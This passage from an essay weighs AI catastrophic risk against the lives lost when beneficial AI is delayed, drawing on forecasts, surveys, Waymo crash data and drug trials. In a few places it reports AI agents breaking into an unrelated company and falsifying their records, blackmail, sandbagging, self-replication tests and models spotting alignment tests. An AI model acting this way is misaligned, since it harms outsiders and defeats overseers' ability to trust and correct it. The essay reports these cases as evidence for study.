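The premise also says that progress may accelerate, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The best evidence comes from a METR team that spent months inside Anthropic. According to the summary of its findings in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The public can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

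nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, accepts the speed-up but questions the cause. OpenAI's progress doubled in pace once, in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's progress doubled in pace once, in late 2025. The simplest reading may be that the same training method reached Anthropic a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, and finds none at all on a benchmark that allows only five attempts at a piece of code and no outside tools. A new training method gives a one-time boost to the pace, while AI that improves AI could keep raising it, so a good deal depends on who is right. METR had data that nostalgebraist did not, but readers have to take that on trust.

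More direct evidence of AI doing research is mixed. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October study that found coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people still have to review it all.

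The METR assessment changed forecasts sharply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's figures.

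Their record is decent but not perfect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and they later revised this to 75%. A forecast that moves so far in three months, mainly because of one partly redacted report, could easily move again. But the premise doesn't depend on 2027 being right, because even 2032 would be soon given how long the research might take.

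### Mars, and normal technology

AI agents have now broken into a company that had nothing to do with their task, so worrying about evil AI is no longer premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before people have settled the planet. This was reasonable for the systems of the time, which labelled photographs and transcribed speech.

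Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more durable objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because people rightly hesitate to trust new tools where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. They also cite a widely sold program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. On this view, society will have decades to adapt, and a jump in a benchmark score is a poor measure of the danger.

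The evidence from 2026 on how fast AI is spreading is mixed. Revenue is a crude measure of diffusion, but customers don't usually pay for tools they don't use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Electric motors did not spread that fast. But OpenAI's revenue has reportedly fallen $20 billion short of earlier projections, and the review bottleneck in software is the kind of friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

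Their objection does not fully account for AI developers, who are the first users of their own models and can use them to speed up AI research before any hospital or factory changes how it works. Both of the serious incidents of July 2026 happened during tests, before any customer was involved. Slow diffusion therefore protects well against harms from wide use, such as a bad medical tool in every clinic, but much less against harms that start inside a laboratory.

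### Alignment work lags behind

The share of AI research that goes to safety depends heavily on who counts and what they include. At two of the leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, 999 of the 11,979 papers accepted in 2026 were about AI safety, or 8.3%. In 2019, the share was 0.3% across those two conferences and a third, NeurIPS. An AI model made this count from titles and abstracts, so the line between safety and other research is imprecise. The count also leaves out company reports and blog posts, where much of the work appears. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports an older Georgetown University figure of about 2% of all AI papers from 2017 to 2022. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%, but included work on ordinary reliability.

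*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the usual source for headcounts, estimates that about 600 full-time staff work in technical safety research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author listed the known organisations, checked their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and then made a self-described intuitive guess for each. The estimates of only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind surprised some readers. One reader noticed that the author keeps revising past figures upwards, and suggested that the current count may be too low by 50–100%. According to the post, technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year, while another reader put growth in capabilities research at more like 30–40%. If both rates are right, safety researchers are a shrinking share of AI researchers even though their number is growing.

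Spending figures are rarer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July, about half as much as AI-driven research used. One week at one company is weak evidence for any general claim, and a company that makes safety part of its public identity may not be typical.

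A small share doesn't prove that alignment research lags, because a small problem might need only a small share. Whether its methods keep up with the models is better evidence. METR's Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. Alignment tests therefore become less useful as models improve, while capability tests mostly don't, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks. METR also rated Anthropic's models low-risk because they were not yet capable of much worse, which again suggests that alignment methods are not keeping up.

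Some developers now say so themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The premise holds up well, although safety research has grown quickly, if unevenly, since 2019. Of 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 were about interpretability (understanding what happens inside a network) and only nine were about control (keeping a possibly misaligned model from doing damage).

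### Some failures could not be undone

A company can withdraw a chatbot that insults its customers, but it can't recall a model once somebody has copied the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), and nobody can recall an engineered virus. The most extreme irreversible harm is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. The usual account of how misalignment could cause such a catastrophe involves AI systems doing AI research. A misaligned system that designs its successors can pass its aims on to them, and each generation may be harder for people to inspect and correct than the last.

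There is some evidence on the abilities this would take. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It also found that models could deliberately underperform in an evaluation when testers prompted them to. At that point, the institute had no evidence that any model had attempted either on its own initiative. Since then, the agents that attacked Hugging Face have tried to falsify their own records to conceal what they had done, without anyone telling them to.

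But people noticed and stopped every 2026 incident described so far, which is evidence that today's failures can be undone. The third premise is a claim about more capable systems, and it is no better supported than the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor object for a different reason. They argue that resilience is a better policy than trying to prevent dangerous AI from existing, for instance by restricting who may build it. Resilience means that society can absorb a failure and recover, through stronger computer security, incident reporting and defences that don't all depend on one company. They add that aligning a model can't stop misuse, because a model often lacks the context needed to recognise it. For example, a polite email asking someone to check an invoice can have the same text whether it is honest or part of a fraud.

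They are right about misuse, and the events of July 2026 partly support them, since ordinary security monitoring caught the British test. Resilience is not enough when a failure destroys the ability to recover or spreads faster than people can repair the damage. The disagreement is about whether AI could cause such a failure, and no incident so far has settled it.

### What AI researchers say

In the absence of direct evidence, people often cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts that Grace and colleagues published in January 2024. In late 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe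 disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. A second group answered a version that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. A third version limited the question to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%.

The second result is a reason to doubt these numbers. Extinction from loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet the question about it got the higher median. Answers about timing depended even more on wording. Respondents gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116.

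A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Suppose five of them answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 19%, but two of the five see a large risk and two see almost none. If the middle researcher answered 10% instead, the median would double even though the other four answers stayed the same. Publishing machine learning papers doesn't train researchers to forecast unprecedented events, and they get no feedback to correct a bad guess about extinction. People who care about the subject may also have been more willing to reply.

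So the 2023 survey is poor evidence that the risk is 5%, but much better evidence that the worry isn't a fringe one. Its other questions bear more directly on urgency. After reading a description of the alignment problem based on Russell's, 41% of the AI researchers surveyed called it very important, and another 13% ranked it among the most important problems in the field. More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

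A smaller 2025 survey, Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain the disagreement. The 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both surveys predate the July incidents and the OpenAI figures, so neither shows what researchers think now.

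### Effort spent now lowers the risk

If nothing could lower the risk, alignment research would be pointless however grave the danger. How well does it have to work to be worth the money? The economist Charles Jones has a formula for this. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets the best share of income to spend, s, by

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and η measures how well spending works: if spending rises by 1%, the risk falls by η% of its size. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is around 180. With a 1% risk and η of only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it is worth spending about 1.8% of national income. Jones's fuller model gives 15.8%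 for its baseline values, and neither figure includes the value of future generations.

In Jones's model, even research that barely works (a low η) would justify spending that is enormous by present standards. But Jones has no data on η and only judges 0.01 plausible. When the risk is low and spending is ineffective, the optimal amount in the model can fall to zero. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on the assumption that safety research builds knowledge that reduces the hazard, which is itself in dispute.

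Developers have repeatedly trained away bad behaviour once they had seen it, as Anthropic did with the blackmail, which is evidence that effort helps. There is less evidence that it helps with faults nobody has seen, and some people conclude that early work is wasted because the relevant systems don't exist yet.

Alignment research done before the relevant systems existed has had mixed results. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments of which attempt looked better. They had no chatbot to apply the method to, but five years later learning from human feedback was a standard part of making one. By contrast, the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, and little of this work is used to train today's models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*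 lists the institute's technical research as closed in 2024 and counts its remaining staff under advocacy. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes something similar about law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew the exact form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the ones that mattered. He thinks the risks are now plain enough for binding regulation. Similarly, the objection that the systems to be studied don't exist yet is much weaker now that researchers can study misbehaving agents directly, though it still applies to superhuman agents.

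Others reply that AI will soon do the alignment research itself, so human effort today matters little. Leike's plan for a trustworthy AI alignment researcher is a careful version of this idea, and the acceleration at Anthropic makes it more realistic than it was a year ago. But AI tends to learn research with checkable answers first, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, commenting on the results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

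Designing good evaluations is a large part of alignment research, whereas capabilities researchers can often tell whether an idea worked from a single number, such as the loss. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research well before it can be trusted with alignment research, which would widen the gap between the two while people wait for AI to close it. This could change quickly if models improve at judgment. But until there are better ways to check an AI's alignment research, the thousand or so people already in the field will have to decide whether it is any good.

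## What is lost when a useful capability comes late

If alignment research needs more time, people who would have benefited from more capable AI have to wait, and some of them may die first. They lose the benefits a useful capability would have brought if it had come sooner. The loss would be greater if the capability never came, because a late treatment, for example, still helps everyone who falls ill after it arrives.

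### Estimating the cost of delay

A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

cost of delay = H × s × T

H is the harm each year, s is the share of that harm the capability would prevent, and T is how many years sooner prevention would have arrived without the delay.

About 170,000 people die every day, so for deaths from all causes H is about 62 million a year. Anyone can look that number up, but s and T are guesses. Suppose AI-developed medicine would prevent 1% of deaths and a slowdown makes it arrive a year later. The cost is 62 million × 0.01 × 1, or 620,000 lives. Other guesses give very different answers:

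| Share of deaths prevented | One month later | One year later | Five years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5,200 | 62,000 | 310,000 |
| 1% | 52,000 | 620,000 | 3.1 million |
| 10% | 520,000 | 6.2 million | 31 million |
| 50% | 2.6 million | 31 million | 155 million |

The largest figure is 30,000 times the smallest, and the number of daily deaths doesn't help anyone choose between them. Anyone who says that 170,000 lives are lost for each day of delay assumes that AI would prevent every death, and that delaying AI development by a day delays medicine by a day.

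Medicine postpones deaths rather than preventing them. Saving a two-year-old from malaria may add 60 years of life, while saving an 88-year-old from a heart attack may add three or four. Counting years of life is therefore fairer than counting deaths, though it requires even more guesswork.

New treatments also spread slowly, but this doesn't reduce the total loss. Let B(t) be the number of lives a treatment saves per year, rising from zero to a steady level P. A delay of T years moves the whole curve to the right, and the area between the old curve and the new one is

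∫ (B(t) − B(t − T)) dt = P × T,

however long the rise takes. With slow adoption the same number of people lose out, but later.

T, the delay in the benefit, is the easiest number to get wrong. If a drug needs a discovery by AI and then nine years of testing, making the discovery a year late delays the drug by a year. But if hospitals can't use a diagnostic model until they have new scanners in 2030, finishing the model in 2029 instead of 2028 doesn't delay its use.

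### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument for a large s is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

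Amodei bases his reasoning on where progress in biology comes from. He thinks that more than half of it comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new ways to measure or alter living cells. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. So Amodei expects that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

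His forecasts include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He says he has no rigorous method and will be wrong on details. For cancer, he notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he thinks puts the world on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, though, even 100 years of ordinary progress, the top of his range, would leave the death rate at 13% of today's (0.98¹⁰⁰). A 95% fall would take about 148 years unless progress sped up.

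Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If Amodei is right, each year's delay to a cure that prevented 95% of those deaths would mean about 9.5 million more deaths. Yet he doesn't conclude that AI should go faster. He spends more of his time on the risks because he thinks market forces will bring most of the benefits regardless, while the risks depend on what people do.

### Andreessen's charge of murder

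In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he thinks AI can fix causes of death including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

Murder is the wrong word for delaying a useful model, since murder ordinarily requires an intention to kill. A legislator who votes for six months of safety testing doesn't intend anyone's death and can't know whether the vote will cause one. And if delaying a useful model is murder, so is releasing one that helps somebody make a weapon, so calling either one murder doesn't help anyone decide between them.

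A second article in Fortune the next day asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives AI could end. The first question was fair in 2023, when the well-known call for a pause concerned the most powerful general models. But a general model that writes software can also help a cancer researcher, so slowing general models would slow some medical research too, even if nobody wanted that.

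### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Amodei conceded in 2026 that people mostly find the promise to cure cancer deceptive. According to Transformer, he thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

AI's clearest success so far has been proving long-sought theorems. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and nobody has to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow. Few people die because a proof comes late, though. The delay is still a loss, but nobody has a good way to compare it with the loss from a late drug.

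The best medical evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused trouble, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which tend to be the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that AI support did no worse, although the difference may be due to chance. The trial has not yet shown fewer deaths.

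Drugs are further behind. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people. Takeda's zasocitinib, a drug for psoriasis, which is rarely fatal, had got further by the end of 2025, when the company announced success in two large late-stage trials. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so calling it "AI-designed" overstates AI's role.

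An estimate of s based on results in patients, rather than on forecasts, would have to be very small. This doesn't refute Amodei's essay, which describes AI more powerful than these systems.

### Benefits that don't need a stronger frontier model

The software in the Swedish trial only reads mammograms. A pause in developing frontier models would not affect it, so an estimate of the benefits lost to such a pause shouldn't include it. The same is true of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

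Narrow systems like these could do a lot of good. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that almost everyone whose breast cancer is still localised survives five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. On this view, AI that caught more cancers early would already be a large part of a cure. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early detection, because finding a tumour sooner starts the five-year count sooner even if it doesn't change when the patient dies, but treatment does work better on small tumours.

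The cardiologist Topol (2026) complains that AI leaders make promises about medicine but remain vague about how they will be fulfilled. He himself looks for more accurate diagnosis, better relations between doctors and patients, and prevention of disease. Hospitals could pursue much of this with existing models.

Other benefits plausibly need stronger models. "The costs of caution", an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that anyone who thinks people could cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a much earlier cure once AI can do the research. One reader replied that nobody needs artificial general intelligence to cure cancer, and that there is a middle way between racing to build it and stopping all AI. The reader may be right about cancer, but anyone who expects the cure to need a century of discoveries has a reason to want more researchers, including artificial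 ones, and an AI system that only reads mammograms can't do that research.

The development of general and narrow AI models isn't fully separate, because scientists use general models to write the code for narrow ones, and projects of both kinds compete for the same engineers and chips. Pausing the development of frontier models would therefore slow some narrow work and might free resources for other narrow work. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

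### Driverless cars and RAND's model of waiting

Driverless cars are the best case for measuring the harm of delay, because people count road deaths carefully and some cities have had the cars for years while others have not. Regulators were also debating whether to wait for better driverless cars long before anyone proposed pausing chatbots. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, tried to answer his question with a model, which they described in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

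In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves compared three policies. One lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios that varied when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve. For each scenario, they compared the total road deaths under the three policies.

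Early release doesn't save many lives at first. If driverless cars drove a tenth of all miles and caused 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would prevent 352 of the 35,200 annual deaths Rosekind cites. At 90% safer, they would prevent 3,168. Most of the gain comes later, because cars released early improve with experience and become more common during the years when stricter policies would keep them off the road. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the permissive policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under every combination tested. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

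The case for releasing driverless cars early assumes that they improve faster on public roads than in testing, and that the public will tolerate their crashes in the meantime. The second assumption failed for Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and General Motors gave up on the service in December 2024. If early release leads to crashes like this one, it can delay the technology.

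### What Waymo's crash data show

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has since produced better evidence than any model could. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82% fewer, and the number of crashes avoided is

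271.3 × (3.77 − 0.67) ≈ 841.

In a September post, Waymo estimated from this that at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming one injured person per crash. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% rarer. That figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

The human crash rate is hard to estimate because nobody records every crash. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total miles driven for ordinary passenger cars in the same counties, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a suburb. Finally, they raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. If people actually reported every injury crash, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's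 advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

The comparison has other gaps. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. None of the cities has much snow. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car does better than that average. The cars also keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Deaths, which Kalra and Groves modelled, are too rare to compare precisely over the distance Waymo has driven. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so human drivers at the national average would have had only three or four deaths over that distance.

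The company has an interest in such numbers, but it published the underlying data, and outsiders have reached a similar result using a different method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, analyzed the crash reports that driverless car companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

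IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because other companies don't disclose how many miles their cars drive without a human. IIHS president David Harkey thinks the results show that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale, but that the federal data are too poor for monitoring a large expansion. The Waymo results also don't show that other companies' cars are safe.

### Cities and states that keep the cars out

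On injuries, Waymo has passed the 75% mark that Kalra and Groves treated as close to perfect. Some places keep it out anyway. In June, Popa (2026) reported in *New York City has defeated Waymo* that the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions were blocking the service in New York while it ran in ten other American cities. After a union representing 70,000 gig workers objected, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* that the city considered the requirement partly for safety but more to protect drivers' jobs.

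The average rates give a rough estimate of how many injury crashes such a ban would add. Suppose driverless taxis would drive 100 million miles a year in a city. If all those miles replaced human driving, a year's ban would lead to about 310 more injury crashes (377 − 67). But some passengers would otherwise have taken the subway, which causes almost no road crashes. If half the miles replaced subway trips, the ban would lead to about 120 more (188 − 67). A city might decide to protect its drivers' incomes despite the extra crashes.

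These disputes are weak evidence that fear of AI leads to deaths, since the opponents mostly object to losing work. Others object to the cars getting in the way. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, traces the city's scrutiny of Waymo to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage, problems that injury rates don't measure.

In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. Waymo, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, then stopped it across the country (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Local transport officials in San Diego, where there had also been an incident at a trolley station, asked for more control over where the cars may go (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Waymo's published comparison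 can't show whether the freeway ban increases or reduces deaths, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

### Whether clinical trials are the real bottleneck

Cars produce results every day, but a new drug usually spends years in clinical trials, and most drugs fail them. Many critics of Amodei's forecast therefore think more intelligence would make little difference to drug development.

Amodei anticipated this. He agrees that trials involve needless bureaucracy, but blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge trial to distinguish that from chance. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. He also cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved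 in nine months and which he thinks they could have approved in about two.

A trial with fewer patients isn't always shorter, though. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who lost her father to cancer, has written an essay against the idea that superintelligence will cure the disease. The *AI vs Cancer summary* of her essay answers the vaccine example by noting that Covid runs its course in two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades. Researchers testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds have to wait until some of them would have developed it. She also warns that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI that learns from the published literature will learn its errors too.

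In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo disputes a later remark by Amodei that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle to progress.

These objections considerably weaken the forecast of a century's progress in a decade. But they don't weaken the case against delay as much as they seem to, because a drug discovered later still reaches patients later, however long the trials take. If AI finds a drug in 2031 instead of 2030 and testing takes ten years either way, patients get it in 2041 instead of 2040, and those who needed it in that year go without.

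A delay does less harm if trials are scarce and ideas are not. Suppose hospitals can run 100 trials a year and researchers already have 300 good candidates. Then it hardly matters if a 301st arrives a year late, unless it is much better than the rest. Reforming trials would then also save more lives than building a stronger model, and Javorsky thinks people could reform such systems today.

### Whether a forgone benefit is a harm

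Some supporters of regulation accept that people may die because of delay but object to calling that a harm. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the neighbours who get cancer. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure doesn't harm the patients who die that year, because the disease killed them and they had no right to the scientist's work. On this view, slowing AI is more like the scientist's retirement than the factory's pollution.

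Opponents answer that regulators stop other people from working, which is more like forcing a surgeon at gunpoint to abandon an operation than like a surgeon choosing to retire. They add that what people call the delay makes no difference to a patient who dies waiting.

The comparison with the surgeon works best when a treatment exists and somebody blocks it. It is much weaker when the cure is undiscovered, the model that would help find it hasn't been built, and no one can name a patient it would have saved. Critics of slow drug approval in the United States call such patients the "invisible graveyard". Being unable to name them doesn't make them imaginary, since nobody can name the people who were spared by the 841 crashes Waymo avoided either.

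The distinction between harming people and failing to help them is a good reason to reject Andreessen's talk of murder, but not to ignore the people who die waiting. A government choosing between two policies should want to know how many people die under each, and Nick Bostrom counts the deaths on both sides in his work on the timing of advanced AI. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can give the deaths caused more weight. If each counts three times as much, releasing a model that would kill 1,000 people is justified only if it saves more than 3,000.

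### A patient who would rather wait

In June 2026, The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* argued for waiting, though its author has a lot to lose by it. Emma Pierson is a computer scientist at Berkeley who works on AI for medicine, and Amodei was once her mentor. She carries a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely. About one in four carriers gets breast cancer by 40. Her mother, who also has the mutation, was diagnosed with breast cancer at 45. Pierson was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed when she wrote the essay.

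She doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI does best where it can practise endlessly and see the exact result of each attempt, as in chess or mathematics. Data on cancer are finite, and experimenting freely on patients would be wrong. She says most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI laboratories do. She also thinks medicine has barely used the AI it already has. AlphaFold has yet to transform drug development, and many hospitals don't use the AI systems that read medical images as well as radiologists or better.

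If more powerful AI did nothing but cure cancer, Pierson would still cheer for it. But the same models affect everything else, and she thinks society is moving too fast to make those effects good. Her main example is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 that month. The company and the government both imposed restrictions within days.

Pierson's doubt about an early cure matters more for her own prospects than for the total number of deaths caused by delay. Moving a cure from 2050 to 2051 would cause about as many deaths as moving it from 2030 to 2031, though different people would die. Her point about unused AI is stronger. If data, trials and adoption are what hold medicine back, a year's slowdown in frontier models might delay a cure by only a few months. Under Amodei's forecast of a 95% reduction in cancer deaths, a three-month delay would still mean about 2.4 million more deaths. Someone who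 shares her doubts about speed but accepts his forecast therefore needs a serious danger to justify even a short wait. Pierson rejects the forecast, which makes her choice easier to defend, and she thinks the dangers are serious anyway. A patient with a year to live might reasonably choose differently.

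## When caution is excessive: the precautionary principle and past technologies

Pierson's fear of what fast AI progress will bring doesn't make her wrong. A hiker who backs away from a bear is afraid too, and is right to be. Giving up a technology's benefits out of fear is a mistake only if the evidence available at the time favoured allowing the technology.

### Two errors and a simple rule

Rules can fail by blocking something that would have been safe and useful (a false alarm) or by allowing something that turns out to be harmful (a missed danger). Stricter rules produce more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, while better evidence can reduce both.

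Let p be the probability that a technology is harmful, H the harm it would then do, and B the benefit if it is safe. Blocking it is right when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

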